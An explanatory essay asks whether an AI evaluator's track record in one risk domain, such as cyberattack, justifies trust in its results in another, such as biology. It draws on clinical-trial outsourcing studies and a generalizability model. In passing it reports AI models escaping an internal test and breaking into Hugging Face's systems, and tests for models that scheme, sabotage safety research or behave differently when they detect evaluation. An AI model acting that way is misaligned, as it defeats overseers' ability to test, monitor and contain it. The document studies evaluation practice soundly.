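# Does an AI evaluator's track record in one risk domain justify trust in its results in another?

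## Who tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and what is a track record?

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or reviews a developer's claims about the safety of its models. Evaluators may be companies, non-profits or government bodies. They work mostly on "frontier" models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outsiders confirm the company's claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards, or add evidence to them, and guard against blind spots.

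Readers of an evaluator's report can check very little of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and that interpreting those details takes expertise. A minister or an insurer who reads that a model poses no serious biological risk therefore relies on the evaluator's reputation. The evaluator usually earned that reputation in a particular field, which may not be biology.

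### From a test to a judgement of risk

One fear about biological misuse is that a model could help someone with little training to make and release a pathogen. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They might ask the model to find the mistake in a failed virology procedure, or recruit novices for harmless laboratory work and give half of them the model. If that half does better, the difference is the model's "uplift", which means how much better people perform a risky task with the model than without it.

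The evaluator also has to get the model to show what it can do, a step called elicitation. A model that fails on a bare prompt may succeed with search tools, with more computing time, or in a version that its developer has not trained to refuse. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, and readers cannot detect this from the score. The evaluator then judges whether the model poses a serious risk, and this judgement is what outsiders read. It goes well beyond the measurement, because it also depends on how closely the stand-in task resembles the real one, on which real obstacles the test left out, and sometimes on safeguards that the evaluator never tried to break.

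Many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, with the tester asking questions as a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Models now work as agents, running commands and using software for hours, so testers have to build simulated environments for them to act in. Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe one they built for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and tested whether the models would sabotage safety research. They also checked whether the models could tell the test from real use, because a model that can may behave well only during tests.

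A risk domain is a kind of harm that evaluators test for separately, such as biological misuse. In a typical cyberattack test, evaluators have a model attack a simulated company network and record how far it gets. A persuasion test might measure how much a conversation with the model changes people's views on a policy. Tests of autonomous action measure what a model can do unsupervised, for example whether it can finish a software project that would take a skilled programmer a day. Alignment tests, such as the UK institute's sabotage scenarios, measure what a model tends to do when it has the choice.

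There are no agreed borders between these domains. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security (theft of the model, for example) and social effects such as addiction. They put cyberattacks and biological misuse in the same category, although testing for one requires network engineers and testing for the other requires virologists. How far an evaluator has moved when it changes domain therefore depends partly on the classification used.

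### The evaluators and their specialities

| Evaluator | Kind of body | Made its name in |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) | Non-profit | Autonomous action, especially how long a software task a model can complete alone |
| Apollo Research | Private research organisation | Deception, scheming and sabotage by models |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological misuse, especially virology |
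| Irregular | Company | Cyberattack |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Several domains, among them cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, and alignment |
| US CAISI (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | Government body | National-security risks from cyberattack and from biological and chemical weapons |

The four private organisations each have a main field, while the two government bodies have wider remits. At one year old, Apollo Research (2024) described itself as focusing on deceptively aligned AI, meaning systems that only appear to share their developers' aims. It was still working in that field in July 2026, when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. METR has broadened its work more. When it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026,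 its plans for the money included its main field, autonomous abilities, but also the evaluation of monitoring systems, risk assessments and the investigation of AI incidents.

There are too few private evaluators to do all the work. Brundage and colleagues count increasing their number quickly, without losing quality, among the field's most urgent problems. They also expect that a single organisation will sometimes lack the expertise for a full audit, and suggest using subcontractors or consortia. These take time to arrange, so a developer in a hurry may well prefer to ask an evaluator it already knows to test a second domain.

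### What a track record consists of

A track record is an evaluator's past results together with the later events or better tests that showed whether those results were right. Fifty published evaluations count as a track record only to the extent that they have been checked in this way.

Whether a test result deserves belief depends on the test's reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently the test gives the same result when the same person repeats it or someone else runs it. Validity is how well the result supports the conclusion the evaluator draws from it. Suppose a model scores 71, 72 and 71 per cent on three runs of a multiple-choice virology quiz. The quiz is reliable, but the agreement between runs doesn't show whether the model could help a novice succeed in a laboratory, which is a question of validity.

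A process record consists of an evaluator's published methods, corrections and disclosed limits, and is evidence of how carefully the evaluator works. An evaluator can have a good process record without a record of correct conclusions, and vice versa. For example, a firm might declare five models in a row safe from biological misuse and be right every time, yet publish nothing about how it tests. If 95 in 100 models of that generation were harmless anyway, a firm that always answered "safe" without testing would still get all five right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). A more careful competitor might publish its tasks and publicly correct a scoring error, yet have no conclusions that anyone can check, because the developers kept every model it tested away from people who might have misused it.

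METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of a process record. METR (2026) opened its report by noting that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. It also warned that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on its choices of method. METR has also disclosed two of its own security incidents from earlier in the year, one of which was the theft of a key that gave access to public models. These disclosures suggest that METR is candid, but they don't show that its measurement was right, and the approval requirement is a reason to read the report with some caution.

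### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model over a remote connection. That July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished product could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model.

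Apollo's remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. There had been two short trials, and in both METR did work different from what it was known for. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that in March one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

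On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the terms. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The companies have since promised to hire their external auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment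 refers to a single auditor for controls that span at least four fields, and few of the organisations in the table could claim a record in all of them.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it has given a team from METR what it calls employee-like access, and that METR will publish its own risk assessments. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work as evaluators for Anthropic, and the company is in early talks with Hugging Face. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks evaluators for independence and for expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. These criteria are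 general and don't include knowledge of a specific risk domain, such as virology or network security.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four embedded assessors, whose scopes are much narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo has six people on site for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this question into whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

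According to OpenAI's page, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitors under a preliminary agreement. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations and judge how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

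Critics saw the narrowness as a broken promise, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-like access in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), by the broadcaster NPR, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes" and of assessors who cannot see the company's internal messages. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The complaint about access is fair, but a narrow scope at least makes clear what the evaluator has examined, and these four evaluators mostly keep to questions near their own specialities.

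The risk is that readers will infer more from the reports than their scopes allow. None of the four briefs covers biological or chemical misuse. Yet according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the programme as honouring its commitments under the accord, whose controls cover both. Four alignment reports that found no problems would not help answer the biological question, unless the assessors' reputation somehow counts as evidence there too.

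### The question, stated precisely

Suppose two evaluators each report that a new model would give a novice no meaningful help with a pathogen. One has tested models for cyberattack abilities for years, and later events have confirmed its results. The other has no track record in any domain. Their biological tests look equally good on paper. How much more should we believe the evaluator with the cyber record? More generally, how much should a good track record in domain A increase our trust in a result in domain B?

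Put this way, the answer is an amount, which could be zero. It also depends on what "good results" means. A record of correct conclusions about cyberattack is different evidence from a record of careful, candid work on it, and there is no reason to assume that both carry over to biology equally well. The kind of result in B matters too. An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability can often demonstrate it to other experts, who then don't have to take much on trust. When an evaluator finds nothing, others have to trust that its search was thorough, so its reputation from another field matters most in that case.

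## Does success in one area of medicine predict success in another?

Drug companies have faced a similar question since the 1980s, when they began paying outside firms, called contract research organisations (CROs), to run clinical trials for them. When a CRO that has run a dozen good cancer trials bids for a heart failure trial, the client has to decide how much weight to give the cancer trials. People in the industry often caution that success in one therapeutic area (a branch of medicine in which companies develop drugs, such as oncology or cardiology) does not reliably predict success in unrelated ones. Medicine is a good place to check this because economists have studied the outcomes of thousands of drugs from hundreds of firms, while no comparable research exists for AI evaluators.

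### What clients want from a CRO

Some CROs do laboratory work before a drug reaches patients, such as testing whether it is toxic. Others run the trials. According to *An Innovator's Guide to Choosing a CRO* (2024), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), these CROs choose the hospitals that will take part, check that the hospitals follow the protocol, manage and analyse the data, report side effects and prepare documents for regulators.

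Most of these tasks are much the same in cancer as in heart disease. The medical questions differ, such as which patients to enrol, which side effects to expect and how to tell whether a patient has improved. Hammeke (2013) similarly notes in *The Top CROs By Therapeutic Indication Share Strong Regulatory And Productivity Performance* that trials generally follow the same regulatory standards, but disease-specific measures can vary greatly.

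*Acquiring Knowledge Within and Across Firm Boundaries*, a study of projects at 53 drug firms, reports that the firms were more likely to keep knowledge-intensive projects in-house and to outsource data-intensive ones. A typical CRO's record may therefore be weighted towards work that depends less on knowledge of the disease, and a client who treats that record as proof of medical expertise could overrate the CRO.

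inSeption Group states the caution most bluntly. In *Get Who You Want, Not Who They Have*, it complains that large CROs exaggerate the benefit of staff with backgrounds in several areas, and that "being effective in one area does not mean you can do them all". The company has an interest in this claim because it offers an alternative to those CROs. The NIH has no such interest, and its advice is compatible with the caution. In *An Innovator’s Guide for Evaluating a CRO in Clinical Research*, it suggests that drug developers ask about trials in their product's specific therapeutic area, and separately about experience in managing clinical research. It also suggests requesting past audit reports and references from similar projects, and asking about any trials that ended early.

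Clients cite therapeutic experience slightly more often than other kinds of experience when choosing a CRO. In a survey that Hammeke reports, 59 per cent of respondents said it influenced their choice, against 57 per cent for operational experience and 49 per cent for experience with the trial's methods. Asked how many studies make a CRO "experienced" in an area, respondents gave an average answer of five. That is a low bar, and a CRO can meet it whether or not its trials went well.

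Hammeke also lists the five CROs that clients rated highest in each of cardiovascular disease, oncology and infectious disease. Two companies, Covance and Eurofins, appear on all three lists. The ratings don't show whether both companies were good in all three areas or whether a good reputation in one area raised clients' ratings of them in the others.

Some people in the trade think clients overvalue specialists. Reese (2010), in *Top 5 Partnering Mistakes*, argues that experience in a therapeutic area does not guarantee skill in managing a study, and that a good study manager will succeed with or without it. Reese was an executive at a CRO, so this is a seller's view too. Harder to dismiss is Reese's advice that clients ask for the record of the particular study manager, because a CRO may present its best people when it bids and assign others months later. Panellists in a 2026 discussion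 in *Retinal Physician* also wanted CROs to guarantee the team they had presented, but they considered direct experience of the disease crucial too.

If they are right, part of a CRO's record belongs to its staff and is lost when those people leave. An AI evaluator that hires virologists to enter biology is in the opposite position, because it is new to the field but has some staff with experience in it.

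When choosing a contract research organisation (CRO), vaccine makers in emerging countries seem to care most about procedure. For *Strengthening clinical development activities and preparedness for vaccine manufacturers from emerging countries*, Viviani, Willems and Pagliusi (2022) asked them to rank their criteria. Of 26 respondents, 42 per cent put the CRO's quality system first, 23 per cent its capability and 19 per cent its previous experience. A quality system includes written procedures and audits, and is close to what a process record would show about an AI evaluator. The sample is tiny, but these buyers evidently found a CRO's way of working more informative than its past work.

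### Experience and success at 961 drug firms

Surveys record what buyers believe, so testing those beliefs requires data on what happened to the drugs. *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2005) examined the outcomes of 1,910 compounds that 961 firms developed in the United States between 1988 and 2000. These firms were mostly drug developers rather than CROs, but the question of whether experience in one area helps in another applies to them too.

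A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests whether it is safe in healthy subjects, phase 2 whether it works in a small sample of patients, and phase 3 whether it works in a large one. Firms often test a drug for several conditions, or "indications", and Danzon and colleagues treated each indication as a separate case. They measured a firm's experience as the number of drugs it had previously taken into the same phase, giving older drugs less weight. They counted this both across all of medicine and within the new drug's therapeutic category, one of 13. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of completing a phase changed with each kind of experience, holding the other factors constant.

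| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indications studied | 2,057 | 1,275 | 861 |
| Average success rate | 88.2% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| Predicted success with one earlier drug | 94% | 69% | 51% |
| Predicted success with many earlier drugs | 90% (15 drugs) | 81% (25 drugs) | 81% (30 drugs) |
| Change per extra earlier drug, in points (standard error) | −0.49 (0.29) | 1.2 (0.61) | 2.0 (1.0) |
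| Additional change if that drug was in the same category, in points (standard error) | 0.05 (0.17) | 0.16 (0.38) | −0.35 (0.47) |

Experience hardly mattered in phase 1, where the trials are small and simple, but it mattered a great deal in phase 3. A firm that had taken one earlier drug into phase 3 had a predicted success rate of 51 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for a firm that had taken thirty.

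The last row is the most relevant to the caution. An earlier drug in the same category counts towards both measures of experience, so this row shows how much more it helped than an earlier drug in another category. If only related experience were useful, the difference should be large. In phase 3 the estimate is slightly negative, and its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, suggests a true value between about −1.3 and +0.6 points. An earlier drug in any category was worth about 2 points, though the true figure could be close to zero. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that a firm developing a heart drug gained about as much from an earlier cancer drug as from an earlier heart drug.

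Another finding suggests the opposite. Danzon and colleagues found that firms more focused on particular categories of drug did better in phase 3. They measured focus by squaring the share of a firm's drugs in each category and adding up the squares, so a firm with all its drugs in one category scores 1 and a firm with equal numbers in four categories scores 0.25. A rise of one standard deviation in this score went with a rise of 4.4 percentage points in the success rate. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent level.

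The two findings can be reconciled. A new drug tested by a focused firm usually belongs to the firm's speciality, so the focus score may reflect a benefit of specialist knowledge that the simple count of earlier drugs does not capture. Danzon and colleagues suggest that specialising builds expertise in small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of their sample.

Firms that lacked experience could also get it from a partner. Drugs that two or more firms developed together were 14 percentage points more likely to complete phase 3 than drugs that one firm developed alone. The consortia that Brundage and colleagues suggest for AI audits would work similarly. But the true benefit of joint development is probably smaller. Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2007) object in *A Breath of Fresh Air?* that the sample includes partnerships formed late in development, when companies often make marketing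 deals for drugs that are already doing well.

### Why the absence of a specialist bonus proves little

The data contained very little unrelated experience, so they provide little evidence about firms that move outside their usual fields. In the average phase 3 case, the firm had 9.4 earlier drugs, of which 7.5 were in the new drug's category and about two were not. (The categories are broad, and a drug can belong to several.) The two measures of experience had a correlation of 0.78, and Danzon and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to estimate the effect of each separately.

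The results also changed between the working paper and the published article. The working paper, *Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003), reported some evidence that experience in the same category helped in phase 2, as did focus. In the article, published two years later, the category effect had disappeared and the focus effect appeared in phase 3 instead. The published version deserves more weight, but findings that differ between two analyses of the same firms over the same years are fragile.

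Even the benefit of total experience is open to doubt. A firm with thirty earlier drugs is usually a big firm with more money and better equipment, so its drug count partly reflects those advantages. When Danzon and colleagues added a separate term for each of the 22 largest firms, the effect of total experience was no longer statistically significant. After accounting for experience, seven of those firms had phase 3 success rates that differed significantly from the smaller firms', by between 13 and 34 percentage points.

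This mildly supports carrying trust from one field to another, because each firm's term applies to all its drugs, whatever the category. It doesn't prove that the good firms did well in categories new to them, since a firm with excellent results in its main field and poor ones elsewhere could also do well on average.

A more basic problem is that firms choose which drugs to test. In a simple model by Arora and colleagues, a drug costs D to test, has a probability P of passing its trials, and would earn the firm V if it passed. The firm should test the drug if P is greater than D/V. If trials cost $200 million and the drug would earn an ordinary firm $500 million, the firm should test it only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. A company with a strong sales force among cancer doctors might earn $1 billion from the same drug, and should accept any chance above 20 per cent.

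A company with strong marketing in cancer will test more cancer drugs that are unlikely to succeed, and more of them will fail, even if it runs cancer trials better than anyone else. Arora and colleagues name Bristol-Myers Squibb in cancer and Merck in cardiovascular disease as firms with this marketing strength. The effect could hide a real benefit of specialist experience, which the 2005 study failed to find. Danzon and colleagues tried to allow for differences in selection by including the share of each firm's early-stage drugs that entered trials. But that share depends on both the quality of a firm's drugs and how selective the firm is, and their method could not separate the two.

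Finally, the firms in the data often hired CROs. Danzon and colleagues noted in 2003 that the largest CROs probably had as much experience as the large drug companies. A start-up with a single drug might have hired a CRO that had run hundreds of trials, in which case the start-up's own record is a poor measure of the experience that went into its trial.

### Other drug developers, and CROs themselves

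Earlier work had reached nearly opposite conclusions. Cockburn and Henderson (2001), whose study Danzon and colleagues summarise, used internal data from ten pharmaceutical firms for 1961–1990 and counted a project as a success if it led to an application for approval. Projects succeeded more often at firms that did more work in the same therapeutic category and at firms with a wider range of research programmes. The overall size of a firm's development effort made no difference. In the 2005 study, total experience helped, experience in the same category added nothing, and breadth seemed to do harm.

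The samples may explain part of the conflict. Cockburn and Henderson studied a few firms, apparently mostly large ones, in an earlier period, whereas 776 of the 961 firms in the later study had three or fewer drugs in development. A small firm spread over four areas has hardly any experience in each, but a large firm can have both broad and deep experience. The two studies agree on one point. Once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for fixed differences between firms, the benefit of breadth was no longer significant, just as total experience stopped being significant in the later study. In both studies, the firm itself seems to have mattered more than the profile of its experience. A developer choosing an AI evaluator might likewise learn more from how an evaluator's results compare with its rivals' than from the number of domains it has worked in.

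In *Technological area experience, experience diversity and innovation*, Garzón-Vico, Gibbons and colleagues (2016) analysed 3,034 projects that 30 large drug companies ran between 1980 and 2008. Firms that had concentrated on a drug's own area won approval less often and abandoned more projects, while firms with more diverse experience did better on both measures. Firms that combined the two kinds of experience did better still. They argue that specialists without wider experience treat new projects like old ones and overlook the differences. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by treating a biology test as if it were a cyber test.

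The idea is interesting, but the numbers behind it are unreliable. The study measures experience in an area as a share of the firm's time, so a company that had only worked on cancer would score 100 per cent after a single year. The estimated benefit of diversity is also too large to believe. Taken literally, it implies that a firm one standard deviation more diverse than another wins approvals at more than a hundred times the rate. The diversity measure may be picking up a trend over time, since each company's portfolio tends to widen with age.

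All these studies are about the firms that own the drugs, and there is much less evidence on CROs. Macher and Boerner (2006), in *Experience and scale and scope economies*, found that experience within a technological area improved performance most when the firm could combine it with knowledge from other areas. They conclude that experience helps a firm absorb knowledge from elsewhere. Their sample consisted of CROs, according to Arora and colleagues, and the measure of performance was the time taken to complete a trial. Macher and Boerner (2012), in *Technological development at the boundaries of the firm*, report that the fastest way to organise development also depends on the depth of a firm's experience in the area.

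The 2006 finding suggests that experience in other areas may help a firm little when it first enters a new one, and more once it has done some work there. If AI evaluation is similar, a record in cyberattack tests would give less reason to trust an evaluator's first biological result than its fifth. But the finding is about speed, and a CRO can finish a trial quickly and still reach the wrong answer.

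Díaz and Sanchez-Robles (2022), in *Outsourcing of research and development and efficiency*, also studied CROs, using company accounts from 2012 to 2020. They scored each CRO on how much it produced from a given amount of inputs, relative to the most efficient firms in the sample, which score 1. The average was 0.665, and very large and very small companies did best. They suggest that both scale and specializing in a niche can make a CRO more efficient. They found no earlier quantitative study of efficiency in the industry to compare their results with. The scores are based on financial data and don't measure the quality of a CRO's trials, or whether that quality held up when the CRO entered a new area.

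So the evidence doesn't show that a record in one area of medicine is worthless in another. Something about good drug firms does seem to help across their portfolios, although nobody has isolated what happens when such a firm enters an area for the first time. The evidence also doesn't justify ignoring specialist experience, because the studies disagree about its value and at least one likely source of bias would hide its benefits.

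### Where the analogy with AI evaluators breaks down

Whether a drug is approved depends on the drug as well as the firm. Danzon and colleagues calculated from their phase-by-phase estimates that a respiratory drug entering phase 1 had a 30 per cent chance of eventual approval, compared with 78 per cent for a hormone preparation. A firm that moved from hormones to respiratory medicine could therefore see its success rate fall by more than half without becoming any less competent. The regressions adjust for such differences between categories, but not for everything that makes one molecule more promising than another.

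An AI evaluator succeeds when its verdict is correct, whether that verdict is "safe" or "dangerous". Suppose two evaluators each test the same ten models, three of which are dangerous. The first declares all ten safe, and the second correctly identifies the three dangerous ones. If a "safe" verdict counted as a success, as approval does for a drug company, the first evaluator would score ten and the second seven, even though the first missed every dangerous model. CROs are in the same position as evaluators, because a CRO that runs a flawless trial of a useless drug has done its job even though the drug fails. Auditors and credit rating agencies are also a closer match for AI evaluators than drug companies are, since their job is to be right about someone else's product or accounts.

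Drug firms also get clearer feedback than AI evaluators do. Each drug either completes its trials or doesn't, and a regulator rules on the ones that do. Even so, Arora and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Nerkar (2003) that experience may fail to improve a drug firm's performance when feedback is inadequate or late, as it can be when development takes ten years or more. AI evaluators finish their work much faster, but they may never find out whether a model they called harmless was. An evaluator could therefore learn less from years of testing models than a drug firm learns from a few failed trials.

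Clinical trials also have far more in common with one another than AI evaluations do. A cancer trial and a heart trial go through the same three phases and face the same regulator. Their staff train in the same international standard, Good Clinical Practice, and the NIH advises clients to ask a contract research organization for proof of competence in it. A cyberattack test on a simulated network and a laboratory study of novices share no such framework. Competence at running trials therefore probably carries over from oncology to cardiology more easily than competence at testing models carries over from cyberattacks to biology. General experience may well help an AI evaluator less than it helps in the drug data.

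A closer medical parallel would be a study that followed CROs into therapeutic areas new to them and checked whether later trials upheld their conclusions. It would have to count a correct finding that a drug doesn't work as much as a correct finding that one does. None of the studies above did this.

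## How far should results in one domain raise confidence in another?

The drug studies don't show what happens when a firm enters a field for the first time, but a reader still has to decide how much an evaluator's cyber record should raise confidence in its biology results. Philosophers have asked when an outsider can trust an expert's record, and specialists in educational testing have a formula for how well performance on some tasks predicts performance on others. Together, these make it possible to calculate how much confidence should rise, but the calculation needs a few numbers that nobody yet has for AI evaluators.

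### How an outsider can use a track record

When two experts disagree, a novice usually can't tell who is right by following their arguments. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers other evidence the novice could use, including other experts' views, credentials, signs of bias and past track records. Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of these, but the novice would need to know the right answers to check an expert's past ones, and would then hardly need the expert.

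Goldman's solution is that a novice may be unable to check an answer at one time but able to check it easily later. Only someone with special training can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gives right answers before others can check them must have knowledge or methods that others lack, even if the novice never learns what they are. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks a drug that works from the tens of thousands available.

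AI evaluators meet these conditions better in some domains than in others. Other testers can repeat a model's break-in to a simulated network, but they may never check a finding that a model gives novices no help with pathogens. That finding may also be right only because most models are harmless. Evaluators will therefore tend to build up checkable successes in domains like cyberattack, and those who move into biology will often have a track record only in other domains.

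Goldman applies the argument only within a domain, so a record in astronomy is evidence of expertise in astronomy. Extending it to other domains requires assuming that some of what made the expert right is general. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) proposes a half-joking test of this assumption, which is to find the economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when that was a fringe view, and invest in whatever they recommend. These economists have shown that they can pick out the truth from competing claims, so if reasoning ability is general, their stock tips should be better than average.

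### Experts outside their field

Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) gives reasons against carrying confidence from one domain to another. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, a claim that medical researchers tested and rejected. Ballantyne calls experts like Pauling trespassers because they pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to interpret it.

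Evaluators can easily go beyond their expertise by accident, because many questions require knowledge from more than one field. For example, testing whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen takes people who can get the model to show its full ability and people who know where laboratory work usually goes wrong. An evaluator from cybersecurity may have the first group but not the second.

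Ballantyne doubts that experts who judge questions outside their field can often justify the claim that their skills transfer, because in experiments small changes of setting are enough to stop people using what they know. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed similar sums on paper at school. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine didn't recognise the same puzzle when it was about warfare. A good record in one domain therefore doesn't show that an evaluator would do well in another. Ballantyne would similarly want to hear a classical pianist play jazz before believing that the pianist could do so without having studied it.

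General habits of careful thought don't solve the problem either, because applying them takes subject knowledge. An evaluator may require its staff to look for other explanations of every negative result. In a virology test, the explanation could be that the test left out the step where the model would have helped most, which a network engineer is unlikely to think of. People who lack the knowledge will also find it hard to notice that they lack it.

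These experiments show that transfer is unreliable, but it does happen, including in some of Ballantyne's own examples. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when experimenters moved the underwater target they were shooting at. Historians who specialised in other countries interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington less well than specialists in American history, but better than high school students. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, although they must also know when to defer and to whom. Ballantyne allows something similar for experts who work with colleagues from the other field. An evaluator can do this by hiring virologists, but then much of the trust in its biology results should depend on how good the virologists are. The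 philosophers mostly disagree about how much expertise carries over.

### A model with a general and a domain component

If every checked result were scored by how close it came to the truth, an evaluator's expected score in a domain would be the sum of three parts. The first is the average score of all evaluators in that domain, which varies because some domains are harder than others. The second is the evaluator's general component, which is the same in every domain and reflects qualities such as sound statistics or honest reporting. The third is its domain component, which reflects qualities that don't carry over to other domains, such as knowledge of virology.

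Evaluators differ in both components. Let A be the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the general component across evaluators, and let G be the variance of the domain component. If A is large, some evaluators are better than others in every domain, but if G is large, the best evaluator in one domain may well be mediocre in another. Each result also contains noise, with variance S, because an evaluator can be lucky or unlucky with a particular model.

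Now take an evaluator with n checked results in each of k domains, and measure how far it is above or below the average in each. Averaging n results reduces the variance of the noise to S/n. Each domain's average therefore differs from the evaluator's general component with variance G + S/n, and averaging over k domains divides this by k. The variance of the whole record is A + (G + S/n)/k, and only the A in it has any bearing on a new domain. The best estimate of the evaluator's lead in the new domain is its lead so far multiplied by

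weight = A / (A + (G + S/n)/k)

A weight of 0 means the record is irrelevant, and a weight of 1 means one should expect the whole lead to carry over. The table uses A = 1, G = 3 and S = 4 as illustrative values, not estimates.

| Checked results | Weight in a new domain |
|---|---|
| 1 in one domain | 0.13 |
| 10 in one domain | 0.23 |
| 40 in one domain | 0.24 |
| Unlimited, in one domain | 0.25 |
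| 20 in each of two domains | 0.38 |
| 10 in each of four domains | 0.54 |
| 5 in each of eight domains | 0.68 |

Forty results in one domain give a weight of 1/(1 + 3 + 0.1), or 0.24. Forty results split evenly across four domains give 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. With results from only one domain, the weight can't exceed A/(A + G), which is 0.25 here, however many results there are. More cyber tests measure the evaluator's cyber performance more precisely, but they can't show how much of it is general.

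This doesn't matter within cybersecurity, where both components count as real quality and the same forty results deserve a weight of (A + G)/(A + G + S/n), or 0.98. People who have good reason to trust an evaluator's cyber results almost completely could easily forget that the weight drops to a quarter of that in another domain.

The formula can also compare two evaluators who report the same biological result when only one has a cyber record. Suppose the first evaluator's forty cyber results average 2 points above the norm and nothing is known about the second. If both components and the noise follow normal distributions, there is an 83 per cent chance that the first is better at cyber tests, but only a 57 per cent chance that it is better at biology. If the same 2-point average lead came from ten results in each of four domains other than biology, the chance that it is better at biology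 would be 65 per cent. Even a broad record leaves a lot of uncertainty, because it contains no information about the biology component.

### The same formula in schools and on AI leaderboards

The model applies generalizability theory, a method education researchers use to separate the sources of error in a test score. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains it with an imaginary writing test in which students answer several essay prompts and different raters mark the answers to each prompt. The students correspond to evaluators, the prompts to domains and the raters' marks to checked results. Brennan's variances are 0.25 for students, 0.15 for changes in their ranking between prompts, and 0.16 for the remaining noise. With three prompts and two raters for each, the formula gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.76.

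Real tests often look less favourable. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan analyses a Californian science assessment with five practical tasks, such as classifying leaves or finding out why the fish in a lake were dying. The variance between students was 0.298, and the variance in how they did on particular tasks was 0.493. A single task could therefore never give a coefficient above 0.38, however many raters marked it, while five tasks with three raters each gave 0.73. Brennan finds large task-specific variances in almost all published assessments of this kind. Professionals' performance can also vary by task. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of only about 0.2 between 18 anaesthetists' scores on two simulated emergencies.

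Brennan also describes how agreement between raters can make a science test seem more reliable than it is. When every student does the same single task, two raters will often agree closely about who did best, but part of what they agree on is skill at that one task, which would not help a student on a different one. Readers of an evaluator's record could make the same mistake if they took forty consistent cyber results as evidence of general quality.

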